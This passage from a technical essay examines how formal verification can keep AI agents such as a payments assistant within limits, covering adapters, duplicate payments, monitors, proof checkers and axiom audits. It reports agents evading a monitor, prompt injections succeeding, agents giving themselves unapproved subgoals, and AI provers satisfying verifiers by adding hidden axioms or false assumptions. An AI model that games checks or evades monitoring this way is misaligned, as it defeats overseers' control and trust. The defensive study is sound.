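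Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two agents, and every specification passed all three gates. For a simple file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. Specifications drafted with access to the code included a few details from it, but none was empty.

The second agent, which searched documents, was the one whose data didn't fit the template. The safety property about an empty list came from a run without the barrier. With the barrier, the model used the template's field as a stand-in for the agent's own data, so the property at least constrained something. The gates couldn't distinguish the two properties because they damage only the proof file, and the emptiness was in the safety property. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each list in the property can contain something. That check would catch a payments ontology that never records a transfer, but not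 one that records Olsen's transfers under two Recipients.

Expert review is the only one of these methods that compares the ontology directly with what people know about the world. In Wu and colleagues' workflow, a language model drafts each axiom and cites the exact source sentences, and an expert accepts, rejects or rewrites it. The team produced 92 axioms in two days with a high acceptance rate. The high rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the experts were quick to agree. The team doesn't report how many errors the reviewers missed.

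How a reviewer reads probably matters as much as her expertise. If she checks the definition of Recipient as "the account to which the bank sends money" against the bank's manual, it will look right because the two match. Sterling suggests following one thing from start to finish and asking at each step which changes the invariants should forbid but don't. For a transfer, the steps are the invoice, the proposal, the release, the settlement and perhaps a refund. A reviewer who follows Olsen's two invoices from the inbox to the bank will see two payments of 500 dollars arrive for the same person on the same day.

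## The adapters: where a permitted action meets a real tool

Even if someone repairs the ontology so that Ruth Olsen's two accounts belong to one Recipient and share one counter, the gate still can't read a bank record or move a dollar. Adapters do both, and the cap holds only if they do so accurately. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca's team found in three verified systems, 11 were in this kind of interface code, so the bank adapter deserves at least as much scrutiny as the gate.

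### Two jobs and a contract

An adapter can supply facts to the check, as the directory adapter does, or carry out an action the check has allowed, as the bank adapter does. Either kind needs a contract that lists what must be true before a call (the preconditions), what the call does (its effects) and how it can fail (the failure cases).

| | Directory adapter | Bank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The runtime supplies a name | The runtime has recorded a reservation for this transfer |
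| Effect | Returns the Recipient and account that the directory listed at a stated moment | The bank moves the approved amount, once, to the approved account |
| Failure cases | No match; several matches; no answer | The bank refuses and moves nothing; or no reply arrives, and the bank has moved the amount once or not at all |

Programmers often leave out the failure cases, and an adapter can then return wrong facts without any visible error. Suppose the company also has a rule against paying anyone on a fraud list, and the server that holds the list is down. If the adapter returns an empty list, every supplier passes the check. If it returns an error, the outcome depends on the gate. LEANGUARD, the runtime built by Sankar and colleagues, distinguishes an error from "false" and allows an action only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error. Otherwise "not on the fraud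 list" could come out true because the list was missing. This protects the company only if the adapter reports the failure, because an empty list is a well-formed answer and the gate accepts it.

Some tools are hard to write a contract for. For DTap, a benchmark of simulated applications under attack, Sankar and colleagues reviewed contracts for 199 tools, each of which fixes the format of the arguments and the effects of a call on the application's records. The runtime stopped 5,792 calls because the contract could not determine what they would do. These included 2,728 general shell commands, which can do almost anything, and 1,143 financial trades.

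### One payment, two transfers

On Tuesday Harbour Print has already received 350 dollars when the invoice for 120 arrives. The gate computes 470, raises the counter and releases the Transfer. The bank adapter sends the request and the bank moves the money, but the reply gets lost. After thirty seconds without a reply, the adapter's network library sends the request again. The bank treats it as a second order and pays another 120 dollars. Harbour Print has now received 590 dollars, but the counter still reads 470.

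The gate's theorem is still true, because the gate released one Transfer. The false assumption was that one released Transfer causes at most one payment. Write *reserved(r, d)* for the counter and *paid(r, d)* for the money the bank has actually moved to recipient *r* on day *d* at the assistant's request. The owner needs

*paid(r, d) ≤ reserved(r, d) ≤ 500*

The gate's proof establishes the second inequality. The first inequality requires that every payment matches a reservation for the same recipient, day and amount, and that no two payments match the same reservation. The retry caused two payments to match the same reservation. An assistant that could log in to the bank's website would be able to make payments that match no reservation.

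The repair starts with a separate record for each transfer. Before the runtime contacts the bank, it stores "reservation 882: 120 dollars, Harbour Print, Tuesday", and the adapter may send only one request for it. If no reply arrives, the outcome stays "unknown" and the 120 dollars stay on the counter. LEANGUARD does the same and doesn't retry such an operation automatically. If the assistant proposes the payment again, the gate treats it as a new transfer, computes a total of 590 dollars and refuses it.

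The cap is now safe, but if the first request never reached the bank, Harbour Print goes unpaid. No cleverer retry rule can fix this without help from the bank, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, show for a system from Huawei that lets agents operate physical devices. Their argument compares two possible histories:

1. In one history the bank paid and the reply got lost. In the other, the request got lost and the bank did nothing. The adapter sees the same thing in both, however long it waits.
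2. An adapter that never reports a payment falsely cannot report success in the second history without sending another request.
3. An adapter that always gets the payment through in the end must therefore send one at some point.
4. Since it sees the same thing in the first history, it sends another request there too, and the bank pays twice.

So no adapter can guarantee honest reports, no duplicates and eventual success all at once. Choosing at random whether to retry doesn't help, because an adapter that is certain to succeed in the second history is certain to pay twice in the first. Li and colleagues present this as an old problem of remote calls applied to agents. Their proof shows that it arises only if the service offers no way to recognise a repeated request or undo its effect, and no query that tells the two histories apart.

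The bank can remove the first of those conditions by accepting an idempotency key, which makes a request safe to repeat. The adapter sends the number 882 as the key, and the bank stores it with the result. When a second request with the same key arrives, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. The adapter can therefore repeat the request until it gets an answer.

This works only under some conditions. The runtime must save the key before the first attempt, because an adapter that crashed and made a new key on restarting would order a second payment. The bank will probably delete old keys after a while, and would then treat a repeat as a new order. If the request first gets through on Wednesday morning, Tuesday's 120 dollars are paid on Wednesday, but Wednesday's counter starts at zero, so Harbour Print can receive 620 dollars that day. Either the adapter should stop repeating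 the request in time for the bank to act on Tuesday, or the runtime should count the reservation on Wednesday as well.

### What an adapter proof establishes

An adapter proof is a refinement proof, in which everything the adapter does is something its contract allows. The bank adapter moves no money by itself, so the proof has to concern the adapter *A* running against a model *M* of the bank:

*B(A with M) ⊆ Contract*

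As before, *B* is the set of possible behaviours. *M* might include the assumptions that any reply can get lost, that requests with the same key cause at most one payment within 24 hours, and that "accepted" means the money has moved. The proof then covers every combination of lost replies, delays and crashes that *M* allows, far more than anyone could test.

A proof against a model in which replies always arrive would also succeed for the faulty adapter, because its retry would never run. If keys last 24 hours in *M* but the real bank deletes them after one hour, the proof doesn't apply to the real bank. Some assumptions about the outside service are necessary, because without any, the two-histories argument applies and no adapter meets the contract. The proof is useful mainly because it can reduce these assumptions to a few that are simple enough to test.

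The fullest example of a proof at this boundary comes from operating systems, where a device driver is the adapter between the system and a piece of hardware. Zhao and colleagues cite driver bugs as the source of most of the 1,057 security flaws reported for Linux from 2018 to 2022. They used their small language, Pancake, to verify a driver for a common 1-gigabit Ethernet card. The driver runs at close to the speed of the C version, and as far as they know it is the first verified driver for a non-trivial device that also performs well.

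The programmer writes the contracts into the source code. A line marked `requires` gives a condition that must hold when a function starts, and a line marked `ensures` gives one that must hold when it ends. A translator passes the annotated program to Viper, which checks these conditions with automatic solvers. One team member, who had never verified a program before, rewrote the driver from C and then verified it in about three person-months.

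The hardware made the compiler's proof harder because a network card changes the contents of some memory addresses on its own. The proofs that Pancake inherited from CakeML assumed that nothing outside the program touches its memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave reads and writes of shared memory their own instructions and made each one an observable event, like a message to the bank, which the compiler must preserve. The formal meaning of Pancake takes a model of the outside world as a parameter, so each device can have its own model.

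The driver handles one thing at a time, which makes it much easier to verify. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed 19% of Linux driver bugs to concurrency, and a single-threaded driver has no internal concurrency bugs. A bank adapter could follow the same design, since few companies need to send two payments at the same time.

Two assumptions remain. The network card must behave as its model describes, and the compiler must correctly handle functions that other software calls later, which its theorem doesn't yet cover. The first assumption is safer for a network card than for a bank, because a card's circuits don't change after it ships, while a bank can update its interface at any time.

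### Theorems that leave the adapter out

Most proofs about agent runtimes assume a correct adapter. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is about agents that change their own plans. An agent told to pay Tuesday's invoices might give itself the subgoal "settle everything we owe Harbour Print", which covers invoices that nobody approved. In their design, each change of plan must come with evidence that the new plan allows nothing the original task didn't, and a checker verifies this before the change takes effect.

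Zhu and Wang's main theorem is that no sequence of committed actions leaves the original task's limits. It has eight assumptions, one of which is that "the checked effect is the effect executed". For the payments assistant, that assumption covers the whole bank adapter. If the adapter retries on its own, the bank executes two effects when only one was checked, and the theorem doesn't apply. Zhu and Wang say that the proof doesn't establish that any real implementation meets the assumptions. They also tested a finite version on 96 matched cases. It reached no forbidden state in the 48 where the plan had drifted, and it completed the 48 harmless ones.

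ADF-EA has a theorem about repeated actions that comes closer to covering the double payment. Under this theorem, the runtime permits a repeat only when there is sound evidence that the first attempt had no effect and the contract allows a retry, or when an effect that was achieved has since been undone and the next step needs it. In the paper's examples, which use simulated household robots, if somebody closes a cabinet that the robot has opened, the robot may open it again. If the robot has put an object in the cabinet but the sensor gives no reading, it may look again but may not repeat the placement.

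In the tests of the second situation, the runtime blocked all four attempts to repeat a placement blindly. The agents then gave up and left the cabinet open, so the tasks were unfinished even though every object was where it belonged. The two-histories argument predicts that blocking such repeats can leave tasks unfinished.

Even with sound evidence, the theorem does not rule out duplicates. Li and colleagues point out that ruling them out would also require assuming that a repeat is safe in every history consistent with the evidence, including one in which the first attempt finishes late. Suppose the adapter asks the bank whether payment 882 has gone through, and the bank truthfully answers no because the order is still in a queue. The adapter then sends a second order without a key, and the bank processes both. Li and colleagues also say their theorems describe abstract rules and do not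 prove that every path through their Python code follows those rules.

### LEANGUARD's snapshots and approvals

LEANGUARD has one of the most careful protocols around the adapter, and it clearly separates what Lean proves from what it doesn't. Each snapshot its adapter takes of the back-end system has a revision, a fingerprint of the state that the decision depends on. The runtime keeps the facts it used for each dispatch, so later tool output can't replace them.

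The same fingerprint limits what a user's approval can cover. If the payments owner had to confirm each transfer, the approval would name the action, its arguments, the resource, the revision and the details shown on screen. An approval of 120 dollars to Harbour Print would not permit 130 dollars or a second payment of 120. It would also lapse if somebody changed Harbour Print's account number in the directory after the owner approved the transfer, provided the revision covers the account number.

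A proof checked in Lean shows that, for every policy and every history of events, the running decision procedure returns "allow" exactly when the history satisfies the policy's meaning in a separate temporal logic. The proof also covers the rule that a required confirmation must exist and must not have been used before. It doesn't cover whether the snapshot matches the back-end system, whether every consequential call reaches the monitor, or whether a customer conversation has produced the right record of consent. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its errors caused some of the faulty consent records found in the audit.

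On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls before they ran. The policy denied 1,613 of these, 17 had malformed arguments, and the other 72 failed because of adapter faults, all involving price precision. The adapter detected these faults and the runtime refused the calls, so the only damage was the blocked calls. If an adapter silently rounded a price, this count would not include the error.

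The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the runtime and 70.9% with it when its refusals included explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. When the refusals had no explanations, the agents completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. Most of the drop in completion came from the retail tasks.

On DTap, attacks hidden in the material the agent read succeeded in 22.3% of cases without the runtime and 3.8% with it. In all 289 attack episodes that still succeeded, whether hidden or direct, LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's replies, for example a wrong bill amount or a false statement of policy. A reply to a customer also affects the outside world, but it doesn't go through a tool, so LEANGUARD has no adapter for it and doesn't check it.

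### Complete mediation is a fact about the deployment

Complete mediation is the condition that every effect passes through the check. A proof about the runtime's code cannot establish this condition, because it also depends on which passwords the agent can read, which programs are installed on the machine and which addresses its network can reach. For example, if an accountant stores the bank's website login where the agent can read it to download statements, the agent can use the bank's website without passing through the check, even though the runtime's code is unchanged.

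Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, enforce mediation through credentials. In their design, one component, the Effector, holds the only credentials that can change anything, and another component keeps a sealed record. They prove that every lasting change has an earlier entry in the record if four conditions hold:

1. Only the Effector's credentials can make lasting changes within the declared boundary.
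2. The Effector must record an event and receive a sealed acknowledgement before each change.
3. No other credentials can make such changes.
4. Nobody has stolen the key that signs the record.

The lemma holds because every change goes through the Effector (conditions 1 and 3), the Effector has an acknowledgement first (condition 2), and the acknowledgement is real (condition 4). It is useful because it replaces a claim about everything the agent might do with a claim about who holds which credentials. The payments company could ask its bank for a list of every credential that can move money from the account, and confirm that the bank adapter holds the only one within the agent's reach. But condition 2 depends on the Effector's own code. If the Effector records one event and its network library then retries and sends a second payment, only the first payment satisfies the conditions.

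Rhodes and Kang carry the remaining doubt into their main result. The chance that a record passes validation while the system has broken one of its guarantees is at most a negligible amount, for somebody breaking the cryptography, plus

*ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock*

These terms are the probabilities that a change escapes the record, that an input goes undeclared, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. A leaked credential falls under *ε_tc*. The paper gives no values for these terms, which depend on how well a company manages its credentials, so the bound identifies the sources of risk but not its size. In tests on a single machine, the validator rejected every tampered record in two sets of 10,000 trials. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company that developed the system, say this result follows from the construction and is not evidence of security in general.

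### Watching the operating system

Exclusive credentials suit an assistant whose harmful actions all need a password, but a coding agent that runs shell commands can do damage with files it is already allowed to open. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, handles this by observing what each command does.

Tether runs an agent's command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. From these it infers a list of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and its monitor, written in Lean, checks the list against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. For example, Tether might allow an agent to upload a status report to an outside site. If the agent then copies a confidential inventory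 over the report, Tether marks the report as confidential and refuses the same upload command when the agent runs it again.

Tether's adapter translates operating-system requests into abstract actions, and no proof covers this step. Sistla and colleagues designed it to be conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed from the first to the second, even if none did.

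They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, with these results:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

On the same runs, the language-model monitor built into Anthropic's Claude Code blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones in its default setting. When it also received Tether's policy in writing, the figures were 89.2% and 3.5%.

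The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second need a person or a model to judge content, for example when an agent writes harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit. Tether also can't follow work that continues in the background after a command ends, or what happens inside a database. It can detect and block both, but a company whose agents need a database will not want that. The policy may also fit these benchmarks better than new work, because a language model revised it repeatedly using results on benchmark runs.

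Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files and 7 were contacts with undeclared hosts. Tether's alarms were arguably correct in those 57 cases. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens confidential files even when it doesn't use them. Finer tracing of the same requests would not help, because opening a file looks the same whether or not the command uses it.

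For the payments assistant, exclusive credentials protect better than tracing. A bank that accepts only one credential refuses every other route, including routes nobody has thought of, while a tracing layer protects only against the kinds of activity it can detect. A company can also use both, keeping the bank credential outside the agent's sandbox and using tracing for the files inside it.

### Testing adapters, and testing them again

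A contract test sends real requests to the service, or to a test version the service provides, and compares the results with the contract. It should not rely only on an emulator the adapter's team wrote, because the team can build the same misreading into both the emulator and the adapter, as happened in Dubray's restaurant.

Ordinary contract tests rarely include a lost reply, so engineers also inject faults. For the bank adapter, they would drop the reply after the test bank has paid, deliver a reply twice, and stop the adapter between recording a reservation and sending the request. After each fault, they would compare the payments with the reservations. The faulty retry fails the dropped-reply test.

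Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a simulated device with 17 combinations of requests and faults, such as stale readings, missing evidence and ambiguous replies. It was possible to complete the task properly in 14 of them. They compared ADF-EA with direct calls and with their own reimplementations of two published methods. ToolGate checks conditions before and after each call, and Verified Tool Calls, before retrying, checks whether an effect has already occurred.

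| Method | Completed with sound evidence, out of 14 | Calls that broke the rules | Improper repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolGate | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Direct calls | 11 | 14 | 10 |

The comparison somewhat favours ADF-EA, because its designers chose the faults and the simulated device did not support the repeat-safe keys that Verified Tool Calls normally uses. The comparison still shows that checking before a retry doesn't prevent improper repeats when the evidence is missing or out of date.

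Fault injection can also test the tracing layer of a system like Tether. Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations whose correct abstract actions they knew, carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands, and compared the monitor's decisions on the inferred actions with its decisions on the correct ones. They also had a language model try to get around the monitor on ten tasks. It succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third. One early fault was that the tracing did not account for files with more than one name. The attacker was limited to the actions Tether models, so the result for the third version, like the perfect score, applies only to those actions.

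While the system is running, a postcondition check compares the actual effect with the intended one. It must use a source other than the component that acted. In ADF-EA's contract for a heater, the runtime accepts that the target temperature has been reached only after three consecutive readings from a separate sensor, whatever the heater itself reports. For payments, the company can compare the bank's statement with its reservations every few minutes. This tests *paid ≤ reserved* directly, so it would reveal the double payment and any payment made through the website. The check comes too late to stop the payment it finds, but it can shut the gate before the next one.

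All this evidence is about particular versions of the adapter and the service. The company can store fingerprints of the adapter's code and the tool's published description, and stop payments if either changes. ADF-EA's contracts have versions and fingerprints for this purpose. In Zhu and Wang's system, any change to the policy or to a relevant fact suspends the agent until a new check succeeds, and a change in an adapter's version could do the same. A tool's own labels, such as one marking a request as safe to repeat, are weak evidence. Li and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, requires clients to distrust such labels when they come from an untrusted server.

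Unchanged contracts can also fail when they are combined in new ways. Li and colleagues froze seven device contracts and tried them on six new tasks, and one task failed at the start. The code connecting the contracts to the runtime required an action to make something true that was already true. This mistake blocked legitimate work, which is less harmful than allowing a forbidden action.

A fingerprint detects a change in a tool's description but not a change in behaviour that leaves the description the same, so some tests have to continue as long as the adapter is in use. Every morning the adapter could send one cent to an account the company owns, repeat the request with the same key, and confirm that the statement shows one cent. If the bank has stopped honouring keys, the company finds out before the first invoice of the day. The company also needs a test that waits as long as the adapter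 is allowed to wait before retrying, because a repeat after five seconds would not reveal that the bank now deletes its keys after an hour.

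## The proof checker: what it means that a proof was accepted

The one-cent test shows each morning that the bank still honours its keys. The claim that the gate stays within the cap rests on a proof, and almost everyone who relies on that proof is trusting the proof checker that accepted it.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose each of two facts, *x* and *y*, is either true or false, and somebody claims that these four conditions cannot all hold:

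1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* explains LRAT, a format in which an automatic solver writes down its reasoning and names the conditions each step uses. Its example has four conditions: (1) *x* or *y*, (2) *x* or not *y*, (3) not *x* or *y*, and (4) not *x* or not *y*. Trying all four combinations of true and false would show that the conditions are contradictory, but with 100 facts there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Step 5 of the proof uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that *x* is true. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 uses step 5 and conditions 3 and 4 to show the contradiction. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, and then condition 4 fails. The checker follows the steps and conditions named in the proof and never searches, so it can be a short program.

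Proofs about software work the same way on a larger scale. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement of ordinary logic, whether a proof exists, but a program can decide whether a given text is a proof.

Finding a proof takes more computation than checking one. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, had agents write Lean proofs for 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. An accepted proof cost 4.72 dollars on average, and the agents compiled a median of seven times before submitting it. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks Lean proofs. For 1,000 requests from its users, the service took a median of 0.97 seconds per request. The two papers used different proofs, so this comparison is rough.

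### Small kernels

A proof assistant contains a lot of code, most of which helps people find proofs. Two old ideas keep that code out of the trusted base.

Robin Milner's LCF, a prover from the 1970s, had a data type for theorems. Only a few functions could create a value of that type, one for each rule of the logic, and the programming language stopped all other code from doing so. These functions are the kernel. If a procedure for solving arithmetic problems has a bug, it may fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem, because every step has to go through the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light have the same design, and HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines long.

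The other idea comes from Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath project, started in 1967, used proofs written out in full so that a simple program could check them. Henk Barendregt later named the de Bruijn criterion after him. A proof assistant meets it if it produces proofs that a simple, independent program can check. Lean and Rocq do this by storing a proof as an expression and the statement as that expression's type, so checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type.

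If the payments company stores a Lean proof about its gate, it can check the proof again next year with a program that somebody else wrote. Isabelle can record complete proofs on request but doesn't normally keep them, so an Isabelle user would usually rerun the whole development through the same kernel.

Kernels aren't always small. Lean and Rocq treat 2 + 2 and 4 as equal by definition, so their kernels have to calculate while they check a proof. Large proofs need this calculation to be fast, and fast evaluators add code that users must trust.

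### Verifiers that ask a solver

Dafny and Verus don't have a kernel of this kind. They translate a program and its specification into questions for an automatic solver, usually Microsoft's z3. For the payments gate, let *spent* be the counter before a transfer of *a* and *spent′* the counter after it. The verifier asks whether any numbers satisfy all of

*spent ≤ 500*,  *spent + a ≤ 500*,  *spent′ = spent + a*,  *spent′ > 500*

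If such numbers exist, the solver can produce them and anyone can check the arithmetic. If it answers that there are none, Dafny accepts the gate. In that case the solver normally returns only the word "unsat", so people can't inspect the reasoning behind the answer they most want to rely on.

| | Lean, Rocq, Isabelle | Dafny, Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the proof | People, language models, search procedures | The solver |
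| Decides whether to accept | A kernel that checks each step | The solver's answer to a translated question |
| Users must trust | The kernel, the logic and any added axioms | The translation, the solver, the built-in library and any added assumptions |
| Left for others to check | A complete proof, in Lean and Rocq | Usually nothing |

The boundary between the columns isn't sharp. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites a Lean verification of Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt in which some proof steps ran compiled code instead of passing through the kernel, so part of that check depends on Lean's compiler.

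### Three ways an accepted proof can mislead

The checker may accept an invalid proof. For example, a bug in the solver could make Dafny accept a gate that never increases its payment counter.

A valid proof can depend on a statement that nobody proved. Suppose the gate's counters go back to zero whenever the machine restarts. An engineer can't prove that the counter equals the day's total after a restart, so she adds that statement as an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. The cap does follow from the axiom, so the checker correctly accepts the proof. But the axiom contradicts the code, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would also accept a proof of any other cap, such as 5 dollars. Lean's `sorry` and the `assume` statement in Dafny and Verus also let an author leave a step unproved.

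Finally, the proof may be complete but concern another statement or another program. The file might redefine *total* so that it counts only the morning's transfers, and the theorem would still read "the total is at most 500". Or the proof might be about version 14 of the gate while the company runs version 15, which has a shortcut for regular suppliers. (Whether the right statement fits the world is the question of adequacy, which no checker can answer.)

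Only the first of these cases involves a fault in the checker. A better kernel would not have helped with the restart or the regular suppliers.

### The record of soundness bugs

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a tool accept something false. Kernels have had such bugs, but rarely in the basic rules of the logic. Most came from interactions between two features or from code added for speed.

| Tool | Year | Assumption that failed | Effect |
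|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq, then called Coq | 2013 | The check that recursive functions finish is compatible with a common axiom, that equivalent statements are equal | Anyone who added the axiom could prove a contradiction |
| Coq | 2015 | No data type has more than 255 alternatives for the fast evaluator to number | A proof of a contradiction without extra axioms |
| Isabelle | 2015 | Following dependencies between constants is enough to detect circular definitions | Definitions that Isabelle allowed could prove a contradiction |
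| Verus | 2026 | The check on self-referring types covers every route by which a type can refer to itself | A function could pass with a false guarantee |
| Verus | 2026 | A shortcut for calculations distinguishes any two different shift operations | The same |
| z3 | 2026 | The rules for finite sets give correct sizes | "Unsat" for a problem that has a solution |
| clasp, a solver for logic programs | 2026 | A simplification of certain rules keeps their meaning | "No solution" for a program with two, and wrong "best" answers |
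| drat-trim, a checker of solvers' proofs | 2026 | The solver and the checker read the same digits as the same number | "Proofs" that solvable problems have no solution |

The years are when people published or discussed the faults, some of which are older. Random testing of solvers had already found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in z3. In 2022, Ahmed Irfan and colleagues described XDsmith, which tests Dafny by generating programs whose correct verdict is known. It found 31 bugs in Dafny's compilers and verifier, including cases where the verifier rejected correct programs. The developers confirmed all 31.

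AI agents found most of the solver faults in the 2026 rows. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a project in which agents found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers by comparing widely used tools with verified checkers, another solver and exhaustive lists of solutions. The maintainers of the solver clasp fixed both reported defects within three days. One of the proof checker faults was already known and had a proposed fix pending when the agents found it.

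One of the defects produced a valid proof of the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, ignored commands that limit a condition to one part of a file. It pooled all the conditions, found a contradiction among them and wrote a proof. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof because the pooled conditions were contradictory, even though the problem in the file was not. A checker can prevent this only if it reads the original problem and confirms that the proof is about it.

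### Auditing the axioms and the statement

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard in ordinary mathematics. One makes equivalent statements equal, another lets authors treat related objects as one, and the third allows a choice from any non-empty collection. An axiom audit checks a proof's list and rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom other than these three, including the one Lean uses to mark gaps in a proof.

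AXLE, the service from Xin and colleagues, does this automatically. It also receives the required theorem in a separate file and rejects any proof whose theorem differs from it. In one of their examples, a file defines its own square root function and proves that the square root of 4 is 4. The file compiles, and its theorem looks like a statement about the ordinary square root, but AXLE finds that the names refer to different functions. On a benchmark by the company Math Inc, coding agents submitted files that compiled but contained an extra axiom, although the word "axiom" appeared nowhere in the text. The list of dependencies includes this axiom, but a search of the source for forbidden words would have missed it.

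Xin and colleagues compared AXLE with two stricter checkers on the same 1,000 requests:

| Checker | Median time | Requests with a verdict | Agreement with AXLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 s | 1,000 | |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 999 | 992 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 938 | 938 |

In the seven disagreements, SafeVerify flagged the internal names of helper lemmas, which did not affect the theorem. The agreement with Comparator gives limited evidence about false acceptances, because both tools rejected 880 of the proofs and accepted only 58, and only a proof that AXLE accepted can be a false acceptance. By the rule of three, 58 acceptances without an error show only that the error rate among accepted proofs is probably below about 5%.

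The other two checkers are slower partly because they run every declaration through the kernel again. AXLE assumes that each declaration entered Lean's environment through the kernel, as it normally would. But Lean also lets programs add declarations to the environment directly, and Xin and colleagues give an example where this leads AXLE to accept a false theorem. They have not seen this happen in real requests, and they recommend a stricter checker for proofs from people who might be hostile. A company that proves its gate correct once can easily wait 96 seconds for the check.

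Benchmarks for AI provers show how often the list of axioms matters. Lwin reports that Anthropic's model Opus 5 at high effort solved all 100 tasks in a software verification benchmark under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of the proofs used only the three standard axioms. Some lemmas that the benchmark supplies have gaps or depend on compiled code, so proofs that use those lemmas do too. With Lwin's framework around the same model, 96 proofs met the stricter standard. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports cases from other systems in which the AI added the gap. One model learned to satisfy a verifier by assuming something false, and a filter in another system rejected 12% of the proposed proofs as unsafe.

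Lwin's framework also guards against a proof about the wrong version of a file. It computes a fingerprint of the file that the verifier checked, and accepts the file only if a reviewer approves a file with the same fingerprint. The reviewer is another AI session that has no access to the first session's notes. The payments company could likewise require the source code in the proof to have the same fingerprint as the source code it compiles.

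An axiom audit does not report the conditions stated in a theorem, or the assumptions that connect its terms to a running system. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists such assumptions in a separate ledger. PerMIT is a long-term memory for agents that treats everything from web pages and tools as untrusted until the user confirms the exact value. Its main theorem is that each argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. The ledger records what each assumption supports and where it is weak. One assumption is that the confirmation screen shows values faithfully. Another, listed as a "user-as-oracle axiom", is that the value a user confirms is the one they intended.

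Even with the ledger, the theorem is narrow. A confirmation covers a value and a tool, but it isn't tied to a date, a purpose or the call's other arguments. If the owner confirms Harbour Print's account number for `transfer` on Tuesday, the assistant may use that number in a transfer next month, with any amount the owner has also confirmed. The machine-checked part covers only a single user's memory. Jiang and colleagues prove their results about shared memory on paper, and they provide the Lean files only on request, so most readers can't rerun the checker.

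### Proofs that travel with a program, a plan or a call

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described a way for an operating system to run code from a stranger without trusting them, and Necula developed it in his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. It works as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
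3. The receiver works out, from the program it actually received, the statement that needs proving.
4. The receiver checks the proof against that statement and, if it succeeds, runs the program with no further checks.

If somebody alters the program in transit, step 3 produces the statement for the altered program. The old proof then either fails or happens to prove that the altered program is also safe. Necula and Lee tried this on small programs that filter network traffic, and checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, once per program. The receiver must trust both the checker and the code that works out the statement, because an error in that code would let the checker accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

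Meijer's proposal in *ACM Queue* applies the idea to an agent's plan. Before any tool runs, the agent writes its whole plan as a small program in which later steps refer to earlier results by name, and it must show that the plan obeys a formal policy. In his example, an email assistant plans to fetch the mail, summarise it, and send the summary to the user. An instruction hidden in a message arrives only when the plan runs, after the checker has approved the recipient. But an agent often can't plan everything in advance, because its next step depends on what it reads.

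Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a proof for each call, so the agent can change its plan after every result. The Airlock, their gatekeeper, writes the statement that the agent must prove. For the payments assistant, let *C(s)* mean that no recipient is over the cap when the accounts are in state *s*. Let *M(a, s, s′)* mean that, according to the model of the bank, a transfer of amount *a* starting in state *s* may pass through state *s′*. The agent knows only part of the state, its view *v*. To send *a*, it must prove that for every state *s* that fits *v* and satisfies *C*,

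some *s′* satisfies *M(a, s, s′)*, and every such *s′* satisfies *C(s′)*

Suppose Harbour Print has received 350 dollars and the bank may add a fee of up to 15, which the contract counts towards the cap. After a transfer of 120 the total is at most 485, so a proof exists. A transfer of 140 could bring the total to 505, so the statement is false and a sound checker will accept no proof of it. The statement also requires that some *s′* exists, because otherwise it could be true only because the model allows no results. For example, if the model has no case for payments in foreign currency, it allows no results for such a payment, so there are none that could break the cap.

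Their main theorem is that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. It has four assumptions:

- **Sound checking:** any statement the checker accepts is true, given the permitted axioms.
- **Coverage:** every state that a real operation can reach, even halfway through, is one that its model allows.
- **Control:** the Airlock's own maintenance step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the conditions, and never breaks them afterwards.
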